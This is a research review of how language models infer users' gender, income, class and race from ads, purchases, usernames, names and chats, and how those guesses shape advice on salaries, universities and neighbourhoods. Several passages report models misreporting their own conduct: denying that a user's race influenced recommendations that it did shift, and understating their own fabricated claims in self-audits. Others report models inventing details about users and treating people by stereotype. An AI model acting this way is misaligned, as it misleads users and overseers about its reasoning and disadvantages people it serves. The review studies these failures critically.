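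People and models guessed income correctly at rates close to the 8.3% expected from random guessing, given how much scores can vary by chance over 100 sessions. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o at guessing gender but no better at guessing income. This suggests that a few minutes of advertising contain little information about income, although a larger test could show small gains.

### Purchases

What people buy should be a better guide to their income than what Facebook shows them. *The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) had suitable data for testing income guesses, because it used the Amazon purchases of thousands of Americans who had also stated their household income, age and education. But the study asked models to guess only gender, so it is useful mainly for understanding how models link products to groups.

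The researchers selected 1,781 women and 1,668 men who didn't share their accounts, and gave five models each person's list of product categories. The F1 scores ranged from 0.67 for Llama 3.3 to 0.70 for Gemma 3, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in between.

These scores are hard to judge because Luca and colleagues don't specify in their definition of F1 whether they averaged it over both genders. If they did, always guessing "female" would score 0.34, and the models did much better. If they calculated it for women alone, always guessing "female" would score 0.68, about the same as the models.

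The associations behind the guesses are more informative. For each product, Luca and colleagues calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds that a woman bought it / odds that a man bought it

One set of ratios used the buyers' real gender, and the other used the gender the model had guessed. Bras had a ratio of about 5 in the real data and about 11 in Gemma's guesses, so Gemma linked them to the correct gender but exaggerated the link. Medical supplies were associated with men in the real data but with women in the models' guesses. Vehicle lift kits and DVD players were associated with women in the real data, but the models tended to label their buyers as men.

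The lift-kit result may be a fluke rather than an example of a false stereotype. Luca and colleagues tested many product categories, some with only a few dozen entries, and kept those that passed a test which one in twenty products unrelated to gender would pass by chance. The real list of "female" products also includes birdbaths, dart flights and flexible magnets. A model could also label a lift-kit buyer as a man because of the other items on the buyer's list.

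The written explanations give clearer signs of stereotyping. Gemma labelled one man as a woman partly because he had bought tooth whitener and skincare, although 17% of the men in the data had bought such things. In that answer it treated books as neutral, but it counted them as evidence that another man was a woman.

Luca and colleagues then added a request for an answer that "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". F1 fell by only 0.008 on average, and the models gave no answer for 2% to 7% of people. But the products most closely linked to Gemma's guesses changed a lot. For men, they changed from computer hardware and steering wheels to socks and home organisers, and for women, from bras and skin serum to tea and backpacks.

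Gemma's guess for one man changed from "female" to "male" under the new prompt. Its first answer listed his shoes, sunglasses and trousers as signs of a woman, while its second gave buying more trousers than skirts as a reason he was probably a man. The request seems to have changed which stereotypes the model used, but not stopped it from using them. However, the new prompt also dropped the instruction to explain the decision, which may account for some of the difference.

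### Usernames

A model that can browse the web may need only a username to make its guesses. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the usernames of 1,384 people on X, formerly Twitter. These people had stated their age, gender, class and politics in a 2018 survey.

| Attribute | Groups | GPT-4o | o3 |
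|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 72% | 90% |
| Gender | 2 | 78% | 79% |
| Class | 3 | 88% | 65% |
| Politics | 3 | 59% | 42% |

The choice of groups probably explains much of why the scores for age and class look so remarkable next to those from the ad study. One age group ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33. For class, Alizadeh and colleagues merged "lower middle", "middle" and "upper middle" into a single group, so only people who called themselves lower or upper class fell outside it. Always guessing "middle" could easily score close to 88%. The paper compares the results with random chance, which is much easier to beat than always guessing the largest group when that group is so large.

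The scores for class also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the same usernames, o3's accuracy ranged from 18% to 65% across six versions of the question. If the profiles contained clear evidence of class, rephrasing the question shouldn't matter this much.

The results for gender are more convincing. About 55% of the original survey participants were women, so the models did far better than they would have by always guessing "female". But they may have relied mostly on names and photos, which aren't lifestyle cues.

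Alizadeh and colleagues also set up 48 fake accounts, with posts that GPT-4o wrote for people of different ages, classes and political views. X suspended 21 of them. On the rest, GPT-4o got class right 52% of the time and o3 41%. Neither model could identify the class of an account without a profile picture. For the suspended accounts, where only a name and picture were visible, the models guessed gender and politics about as accurately as for the active ones. With so few accounts, these results are only tentative evidence of what the models relied on.

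### Why income is the hardest

The studies used different numbers of groups, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is the share of the baseline's errors that each method removed, which is how Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit of explanations. Raising accuracy from a 50% baseline to 75%, for example, removes half of the errors.

| Attribute | Evidence and method | Baseline | Errors removed |
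|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Apps, trained classifier | Equal groups, 50% | 65% |
| Gender | Username, GPT-4o | Always "female", about 55% | about 50% |
| Gender | Ads, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Always "male", 63.5% | 31% |
| Age, 2 groups | Apps, trained classifier | Equal groups, 50% | 54% |
| Age, 7 brackets | Ads, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Always "25 to 34", 20.8% | 26% |
| Employment status | Ads, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Always "full time", 56.7% | 12% |
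| Education | Ads, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Always "bachelor's", 42.0% | 5% |
| Income, 2 groups | Apps, trained classifier | Equal groups, 50% | 21% |
| Income, 12 brackets | Ads, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Commonest bracket, about 16% | None |

Income is guessed least accurately from both apps and ads. Occupation can't be compared because these studies recorded at most whether someone had a job, which is much easier to guess than what the job is.

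Income is hard to guess partly because of how researchers measure it. They divide a continuous scale into brackets, but someone who earns $77,000 lives much like someone who earns $79,000, even if they fall in different brackets. Malmi and Weber's classifier had the same problem at $40,000. Bertrand and Kamenica avoided it by leaving out the middle half of incomes, which is one reason their best accuracy is so much higher.

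A person's income this year is also only loosely related to how much they can spend. A quarter of the volunteers in the ad study were retired, and many retired people live partly on savings. A student may live on their parents' money, and a couple may share one salary. Bertrand and Kamenica recognise this problem and suggest education as a rough guide to long-run income.

People also reveal their income less often than their sex. Staab and colleagues could label the sex of 311 Reddit users but the income of only 53. When people don't state their income, a model has to rely on cues like a Fitbit, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Cheap purchases are weak evidence of a low income, because people with money can buy the cheap version of almost anything.

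### Above chance and still stereotyped

A model's guesses can beat chance and still treat people as stereotypes. Suppose 70% of the people who buy a certain tool are men, and a model must guess each buyer's gender. With no other information, the most accurate strategy is to answer "male" every time. This is right 70% of the time, better than a coin toss, but it misclassifies every woman who buys the tool.

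The model's answers also make the link look stronger than it is, since men are 70% of the real buyers and 100% of the guessed ones. This can happen even if the model's estimate of the true figure is exactly right. Luca and colleagues found that bras were more closely tied to gender in Gemma's guesses than in reality. The forced choice between "male" and "female" could explain at least some of that difference, so the finding doesn't show that Gemma overestimates how many bra buyers are women.

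Asking a model for a probability would show whether its estimate is accurate or exaggerated. If 70% of a tool's buyers are men, an accurate model should give each buyer a 70% chance of being a man, while one that exaggerates might give 95%. Researchers could then check whether about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being men are men. The same test would work for income.

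## What models assume when the evidence is silent

A model that has to fill in an income will do so even when it has almost nothing to go on. In the ad study, Gemini guessed the volunteers' income brackets although the ads barely helped. What a model adds in such cases may be a default, a stereotype or an invention:

- A default is what the model fills in for nearly anyone, such as an age of about 30.
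- A stereotype depends on a cue, such as a name that the model links with poverty.
- An invention has no cue behind it, such as houseplants in the home of someone who has only mentioned a cat.

Changing the input helps to distinguish defaults, stereotypes and inventions. A default stays the same, while a stereotype changes with its cue. An invention can change between attempts even if the input doesn't.

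### The default person

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the answers to a 24-question yes-or-no personality questionnaire, with questions such as "Are you a worrier?" For each of 826 sets of answers, the model had to write a biography of the person and fill in their age, gender, race, occupation, location and several other attributes.

The people in these biographies had an average age of 28 to 32. Most lived in big American cities such as Chicago and San Francisco, and they typically worked in fields that employ highly educated people, such as finance, engineering and research. The paper's seven sample personas are all between 29 and 34, and four are named Alex.

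Nothing in the answers pointed to a 30-year-old. GPT-4o had generated them in an earlier study by simulating Spanish students with an average age of about 19. It would be unfair to expect a model to infer that from answers about worrying and parties, and the required format didn't let it leave the age blank. Thirty is a reasonable guess for a single stranger, but a simulated population that averages 30 is a poor match for American adults, whose average age is in the late forties.

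The gender results show most clearly that the defaults come from the model. Given the same answers, GPT-3.5 described 91% of the people as women and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 88% as women, while Llama 3.1 70B described 78% as men and the small Llama 3.2 3B described all of them as men. These figures hardly changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, so a company that simulated its customers this way would get mostly women with GPT-3.5 and only men with Llama 3.2 3B.

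Amidei and colleagues also edited the answers to give everyone the highest score for psychoticism. The average age barely changed, as expected if it is a default. But the share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude, which looks like a stereotype tied to a cue. The researchers worry that the models associate non-binary people with a trait linked to aggression and antisocial behaviour. However, the models saw only the answers, not the name of the trait, and high-scoring answers included calling marriage old-fashioned and preferring to go one's own way. The models may instead have applied a less hostile stereotype, that non-binary people hold unconventional opinions.

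### Guessing who asked a question

*DAIQ* gave models even fewer cues. It had 18 models guess the gender, race, income, location and education of whoever had asked each of 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" In the paper's example, the model described the person asking about the cruise as a well-educated white woman with a high income who lived in a city. Its stated reasons were that women tend to plan leisure travel in advance and that cruises take spare money.

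GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every attribute for almost every question. Llama 3.3 70B appears to have guessed a gender for about 80% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro for about two-thirds. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed gender or race but guessed education more than 95% of the time. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess anything.

Most models guessed education, income and location more often than gender or race. Developers may have trained them to be careful about the attributes that people usually check for bias, but not about class. When they did guess, the models nearly always described the person as white, urban, well educated and well off, and most of them chose "male" more often than "female". GPT-4.1 Mini chose "male" 157 times and "female" 53 times.

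These rates are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to "decide on the best options" and gave only two for each attribute, with no "unknown". A model that guessed was following its instructions. The forced choice could also explain why the guesses were so one-sided, as with the tool buyers in the previous section, because even a slight lean towards men could produce three men for every woman.

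The questions also contain some evidence about the person asking. Someone who asks how to start saving for retirement is probably not a child, and someone planning a cruise probably has some money. The researchers count only declining to answer as correct, but a probability close to the base rate would be just as honest and more useful.

To fix this, they added an "Unknown" option and told the models not to make assumptions based on stereotypes, generalisations or vague language. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, even in the models that had guessed most. The remaining guesses were mainly about education, and nearly always "high". Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell whether the warning helped beyond adding the option. Anyone who uses a model to fill in customer records can easily include both.

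The researchers also checked whether the model's guess was related to its ordinary answers by comparing each neutral answer with one written for a man and one written for a woman. The neutral answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For the questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the version for a man and 0.96 from the version for a woman. This doesn't show that the guess shaped the answer, because a question about caregiving, for example, could lead a model both to guess "female" and to write a more personal reply. A proper test would set the guess while keeping the question the same, as Jin and colleagues' definition requires.

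### Class by name

Names are a stronger cue. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200-word descriptions of someone with a given name and then label that person lower, middle or upper class. In other prompts, they gave the person's race instead of a name. Earlier tests of bias mostly had models complete sentences or answer survey questions, not describe a person in full.

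The table shows how often GPT-4o mini chose "lower-class", with 50 descriptions behind each percentage.

| Group | Name only | Race stated | Americans with lower incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44% | 0% | about 24% |
| Black | 50% | 14% | about 45% |
| Hispanic | 46% | 38% | about 43% |
| Asian | 28% | 0% | about 24% |

The last column works backwards from the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report, which compare the model's share *p*₁ with the real share *p*₂:

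*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

For Black names, *p*₁ is 0.50 and *h* is 0.10, which gives a *p*₂ of about 0.45.

Given only names, GPT-4o mini came close to the real figures for three of the four groups. The exception was white names, probably because of how the names were chosen. Wang and colleagues used the names most specific to each group among babies born in New York City. GPT-4o mini described 80% of the people with "white" names as Jewish, and two of the other models often made them rabbis. These names seem to belong to a particular community, so the average for all white Americans is the wrong base rate for them.

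When the prompt stated the race, the model labeled nearly everyone except Hispanic people middle class. The gap between Hispanic and white people was 38 percentage points, twice the real gap of about 19. But the gap between Black and white people was 14 points, smaller than the real one of about 21, so the model doesn't always exaggerate real differences.

The other models' results differed from GPT-4o mini's and were sometimes inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 38% of people with white names as upper class, compared with 14% of those with Black names. When the prompt stated the race, it refused every request about a white person or a Black man, but described 21 of 25 Black women as upper class. Cohere's Command R+ seems to describe people as rich by default. It placed 90% of white people in the upper class, and 82% of people whose race the prompt didn't specify.

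The models' occupation guesses were even more uniform. GPT-4o mini assigned the job of software engineer to 92% of Asian people, community organiser to 64% of Black people and teacher to 90% of baby boomers. Wang and colleagues had no real distribution to compare these with, but no large group of people is 92% software engineers. If a model picks each group's most typical job every time, it turns a modest difference between groups into an almost total one.

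The figures for class are rough. The 44% for white names comes from 50 descriptions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 31% and 58%, and the difference from the 50% for Black names could easily be chance. The models' answers also aren't directly comparable with the real figures, because the models chose a class and the real figures describe income. All four models date from 2024. The next section covers the incomes that 2026 models assign to names.

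### Three facts about a stranger

Wang and colleagues asked models to invent people, so the models had to make up details. Made-up details matter more when a chatbot is describing its own user. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a benchmark that measures over-inference in this setting.

They prepared 150 personas, each with 15 attributes, and showed the models only three facts about each. One persona, Alex Chen, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing at the weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models then did six tasks for each persona, such as suggesting a birthday gift or writing a dating profile. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the judge, extracting 143,616 claims about the users, or about 13 per answer, and sorting them into four categories.

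The category depends on the evidence as well as the claim. For example, if a model tells Alex, "Your apartment has a modern and functional design," that sentence could fall into any of the four categories. Only the third row below comes from the benchmark.

| What Alex has told the model | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I've just done up my apartment in a modern, functional style" | Grounded | The claim repeats what Alex said |
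| "I bought all new furniture and kept only what I use" | Reasonable | The claim takes one common-sense step |
| "I work as a software engineer" | Stereotype | The claim relies on an idea about engineers |
| "My cat knocked over my coffee" | Fabricated | Nothing supports the claim |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims both count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

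The share of claims that were unsupported ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, with an average of 41.6%. Stereotypes made up 10.5% of all claims and fabrications 31.1%. A typical answer contained five or six unsupported claims.

In MirageBench, the three facts usually include an occupation and the model fills in the lifestyle, which is the reverse of the rural phone user's profile. The stereotypes the benchmark counts are therefore mainly beliefs about what engineers or nurses are like, and its rates don't measure how often a model would wrongly infer an occupation from a hobby.

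Sun and colleagues also varied how well the personas fitted common stereotypes. A third fitted them, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third went against them, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds, and the rest were neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the stereotypical personas and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones, and it was higher for the stereotypical personas in all 12 models. About two-thirds of the gap came from stereotyped claims and the rest from fabrications.

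The rate for neutral personas was 43.9%, almost as high as for the stereotypical ones. So stereotypical personas hardly increased over-inference, but unusual combinations of facts seem to have reduced it. Perhaps models have fewer stock details to add when a persona is unusual, such as a weightlifter who knits.

### How much of it the tasks ask for

The obvious objection to these rates is that some of the tasks can't be done without making things up.

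| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend trip | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
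| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The first task in the table reads "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like". A user who types that is knowingly asking for a guess. The prompt for the letter asks the model to make it convincing, and an instruction for all six tasks asks for specific and personalized answers. The judge also marks claims as fabricated when the request itself implies them, such as a mention that the user is planning a trip when the user has asked for a weekend itinerary. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks.

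The home description and the letter account for about half of the over-inferences. Without them, the overall rate falls from 42% to about 34%. When the models were asked simply to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, the judge faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of their claims. This suggests that the models can usually identify what the evidence supports, and that the request for a vivid, personal answer leads them to go beyond it.

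The tasks don't explain all of the unsupported claims. Choosing a gift for a climber doesn't require any, yet 27% of the claims in the gift answers were unsupported. That is probably the best single figure for how much models add unnecessarily.

The over-inference rate counts unsupported guesses even when they are correct, so it isn't an error rate. The judge checked claims against each persona's full profile, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the unsupported ones were correct. That number would mean little for the 72 personas that a language model wrote, since their "true" attributes may contain the same stereotypes as the guesses.

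The categories also don't separate a hedged guess from a flat statement, though telling Alex that the apartment is "probably" modern is much less misleading than storing "modern apartment" as a fact.

### Where reasonable ends

Whether a claim is a reasonable inference or a stereotype is a matter of judgement. Sun and colleagues count "might be a night owl" as reasonable for someone who was still watching anime at 4am, but one late night isn't much evidence of a habit.

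To check the judge, they had a person label 400 claims without seeing its decisions. The two agreed on the exact category 90% of the time, and on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which was 50% for the second comparison:

κ = (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so this is a strong result. The disagreements suggest that the judge was slightly lenient. The person found over-inference in 14 of 100 claims that the judge called reasonable, but accepted only 6 of 200 that the judge called over-inference. If those proportions held for all the claims, the average over-inference rate would be about 45%.

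The person and the judge disagreed most often about whether a claim was stereotyped or fabricated. One such claim was that a user who had mentioned knitting, a rare parrot and improvising on the piano drank coffee in coffee houses. The judge labeled it a stereotype, and the person labeled it a fabrication. These disagreements don't affect the overall rate, but they make the split between 10.5% and 31.1% less certain.

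Only one person did the labelling, so we don't know how often two people would agree. The judge is closely related to Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of the 12 models. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would show whether that affected the results.

### Models that check their own claims

If models could check their own answers, developers might not need an outside judge. After every answer, Sun and colleagues had the model list its own claims and sort them into the same four categories.

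| Model | Over-inference according to the judge | According to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.6% | 49.0% |
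| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% |

Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference of the 12 models but over-inferred the most. Across all 12, models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it (rank correlation −0.60), a pattern Sun and colleagues call a "Self-Monitoring Inversion". They describe the finding as exploratory because the plausible range for the correlation, −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero.

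Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the correlation is only about −0.33, which is too weak to mean much with ten models. It is safer to conclude that self-reports are useless for ranking models than that they rank them backwards. Some models apply a stricter definition of a stereotype than others, so their totals aren't comparable.

A self-audit is more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had a high rate of over-inference and the other a low rate, Qwen3.6 Plus's audits identified the worse one 83% of the time. Qwen3-8B's audits did so 58% of the time, not much better than chance. A developer could use a good model's audits to decide which of its answers to check first.

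### Guesses that stay in memory

An unsupported claim in a single answer may do little harm, but chatbots such as ChatGPT can now remember users across conversations. Sun and colleagues tested how guesses build up by having each model update a user profile over eight rounds of new messages.

GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, or about 15 more per round. Claude Opus 4.6's profiles reached 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano ended with 15, about as many as it started with, because it replaced most of its entries each round. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries per round.

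Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. In one case, GPT-5.5 recorded in the second round that the user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept that entry after the user described in the seventh round visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

This pilot used only two personas, so the exact numbers could easily change in a larger test. The prompt also included instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which encourages long profiles. Some of the growth is legitimate, because each new message supports new inferences. The models' failure to drop contradicted entries is more worrying than the growth, since the prompt explicitly allowed them to remove such entries.

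## When the guess changes the advice

A model's guess about a user matters most when it affects the answers that user gets. People whom a model takes to be poor, Black or female may get worse advice about where to study, what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. Several studies report such differences, but in some of them the user states the attribute, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

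### Students who state their class

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked small versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma to recommend master's programmes. Each prompt stated the student's gender, nationality and financial class, then asked for three universities "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The researchers tried 360 combinations and scored each university by its place in the QS world rankings:

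reputation = (1200 − rank) / 1199

The top university scores 1, and universities outside the top 1,200 score 0.

| Stated class | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Low | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students. Mistral's average score fell from that of a university ranked about 44th to that of one ranked about 513th. Unranked universities may explain some of the drop, since each one counts as 0 in the average.

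Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping", because scholarships could make top universities affordable for poorer students. The criticism is fair if the models treated a lack of money as a lack of ability. The prompt was about the chance of admission, and its basic version included no grades, so the student's finances were poor evidence of whether they would get in. But a student who mentions money probably also wants affordable suggestions, and the scores can't distinguish that reason from an assumption about ability. The study also doesn't show whether a model would infer a student's class from their hobbies and then use it in its advice.

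### Hobbies that hint at race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) compared stated and implied attributes. They generated about 120,000 requests in which a user asked for five universities, or for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race, as in "Keep in mind that I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning details such as a hobby, a job or an amenity they wanted to live near.

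The researchers then looked up who lives or studies in the recommended places. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the seven models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No cue | Dialect | Hobby, job or amenity | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 36.5 |
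| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |

Dialect made little difference. Lifestyle cues clearly changed which neighbourhoods the models recommended, though less than stating a race did. The cues had a weaker effect on university recommendations. They raised the share of Black students at the recommended universities by at most five percentage points, and had no effect in GPT-4o mini.

These cues were unusually strong, because the researchers asked each model for things "uniquely and stereotypically associated" with a group, then removed any that appeared on more than one group's list. The test therefore measures what happens to users who match the model's own stereotype, and most people's hobbies will be weaker evidence of their group. Some of the change in advice may also just be good service, because someone who wants to live near an amenity found mainly in Black neighbourhoods should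 be shown those neighbourhoods whatever their race.

The researchers also asked the models whether the user's race had influenced the list. When the prompt only hinted at race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. Yet when Gemini denied any influence, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% when the prompt contained no cue. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models hide the role of race. They may be right, but a denial would be partly true if the model went straight from the hobby to the neighbourhood without inferring the user's race.

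Ignoring identity altogether also serves some users badly. White users got almost the same universities whether or not they stated their race, so the default answer already suited them, while a Black student who wanted a historically Black college had to say so. But American cities have a long history of confining minorities to certain areas, and a model that sorts people by neighbourhood without being asked could add to it. Kantharuban and colleagues think that models should use a person's race only when the person wants them to, and should be open about it. A user who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" is fairly clearly asking for this, unlike one who only mentions basketball.

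### Questions after a real chat

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations from the PRISM dataset to avoid inventing users. The dataset's 1,396 participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers added a question to the end of each conversation and compared Llama 3's and Qwen3's answers across demographic groups.

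The questions covered salaries, government benefits, medical symptoms, legal rights and politically charged facts. The researchers designed them so that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking. A salary question, for example, gave the job, the city, and the applicant's education and experience. A few participants may have mentioned their identity in the chat, but in most cases the model could only have inferred it.

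Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users. They also recommended lower salaries to older users and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor. They were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. But some differences favored groups one might expect to be disadvantaged. Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and both models advised users from most non-White groups to see a doctor more often than they advised White users to.

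In some areas, more than half of the questions showed a statistically significant difference between Black and White users or between women and men. Chance alone would produce about one in twenty. This is good evidence that the answers varied with something related to identity, but with thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" rather than the answer, and a small change in probability often leaves the answer the same. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, which are the easiest to sway.

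Ethnicity is also hard to separate from geography in these data, because the vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa. A lower salary recommendation for a Black user might reflect where the person seemed to live, or differences in what Africans and Americans in the study chose to talk about.

### Group gaps of a few hundred dollars

Three of the researchers who had planted stereotyped hobbies in chats later repeated much of Kearney and colleagues' test. Their paper, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used the PRISM chats and 26,521 more from the Community Alignment Dataset, with newer models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.6). This time the researchers recorded the answers the models actually gave and averaged them over 50 questions in each area.

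Many differences between groups were again statistically significant but small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points (2.2 points is about one question in 50), and the largest gap was 4.9 points.

By contrast, the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 from one conversation to another. Comparing that extreme with the difference between group averages makes the group differences look too small, because group averages vary less than individuals do. A fairer comparison in the same paper measures how far apart Gemma's salary recommendations were for pairs of PRISM users.

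| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Belonging to the same group brought the salaries suggested to two users closer by $25 at most. Discussing the same topic brought them closer by $173 to $194, still only about a tenth of the difference. Most of the variation came from something else in the conversations, such as the exact content or wording. That is also troubling, because none of it should affect the salary suggested for a software engineer in Seattle.

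### Whether the model knew who was asking

The researchers also tested whether a strong model could infer seven attributes of each user from the PRISM chats. They gave all 8,011 chats to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. It returned guesses for 7,481 and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The scores are F1 averaged over all individual guesses, which amounts to the percentage correct when each person gets one label.

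| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline on only two of the seven, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. It may still have learned something about the other five, because correct guesses about small groups may not show up in these scores. The researchers also turned off Kimi's reasoning mode to save computing costs, which may have lowered its scores. Still, these results are far below the near-perfect scores on synthetic chats, and probes on two smaller models also did poorly.

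Real chats are a better guide to what usually happens, because few people mention six stereotypical hobbies in a row as the users in the planted conversations did. But PRISM's real conversations average only 3.4 turns, its participants were recruited for research, and the researchers steered most of the conversations towards values or controversial subjects. A chatbot that remembers months of someone's questions about rent, work and holidays has much more evidence, so these studies may understate what it can infer.

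### Topic as a proxy

To find out what did predict the advice, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's average answers in each area. It is a weighted sum, like the one that predicted age from Facebook Likes. Its inputs include the user's demographics and features of the conversation, such as topic, emotion, politeness and readability. The method, called ElasticNet, chooses the weights β that make this total as small as possible:

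Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λ₁Σ|β| + λ₂Σβ²

*y* is the model's average answer after a conversation, and *ŷ* is the formula's prediction of it. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The third penalises very large weights, which helps when features overlap, as topic and word choice do. The researchers chose λ₁ and λ₂ by testing the formula on held-out conversations.

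The formula accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment chats. The largest weight on a topic was about $4,200, while the largest on a demographic feature was $84. The two may not be on exactly the same scale, but with a fiftyfold difference, topic almost certainly mattered more. Conversations about luxury travel led Llama to suggest higher salaries, and those about budgets or job searches led it to suggest lower ones.

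Topic was less dominant in conversations from PRISM, which sorts them into only 22 broad topics. In the formula for Qwen's salary advice after those conversations, the largest topic weight was $68, compared with $54 for demographics. Word categories, such as pronouns or social language, mattered more than either.

A topic is a proxy for a demographic group if people in that group bring it up more often than others do. A model that responds to the topic then treats the group differently, even without information about who is in the group. For example, younger PRISM users discussed job searches more, and those conversations led the models to recommend lower salaries, which helps explain why younger users got slightly lower figures on average. People in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and the models were more likely to tell pet owners to see a doctor.

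The researchers fitted each formula with and without topics to measure how much of the demographic effect topics explain. Adding topics reduced the influence of demographic features by 15% on average. If topics explained the whole effect, that influence should have fallen close to zero.

Even the 15% may overstate the role of proxies. Averaging the paper's results for each dataset separately gives a drop of about 21% for the Community Alignment chats and 9% for PRISM. If proxies explained the drop, it should be larger for PRISM, because PRISM users had more choice over what to discuss, while the Community Alignment researchers assigned most of the opening prompts at random. Some of the drop may come from the penalties in the formula, which can shrink weak features when strong ones are added.

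The paper concludes that topic drives the differences more than demographic inference does. That seems right for age, gender and ethnicity, but it is less clear for class, because neither dataset recorded users' incomes and a model would infer class from the topics themselves, such as luxury travel or tight budgets. The formula also compares the advice with users' actual demographics, not with the model's guesses. Someone assigned a question about luxury travel may not be rich, but a model that wrongly inferred they were could still recommend a higher salary.

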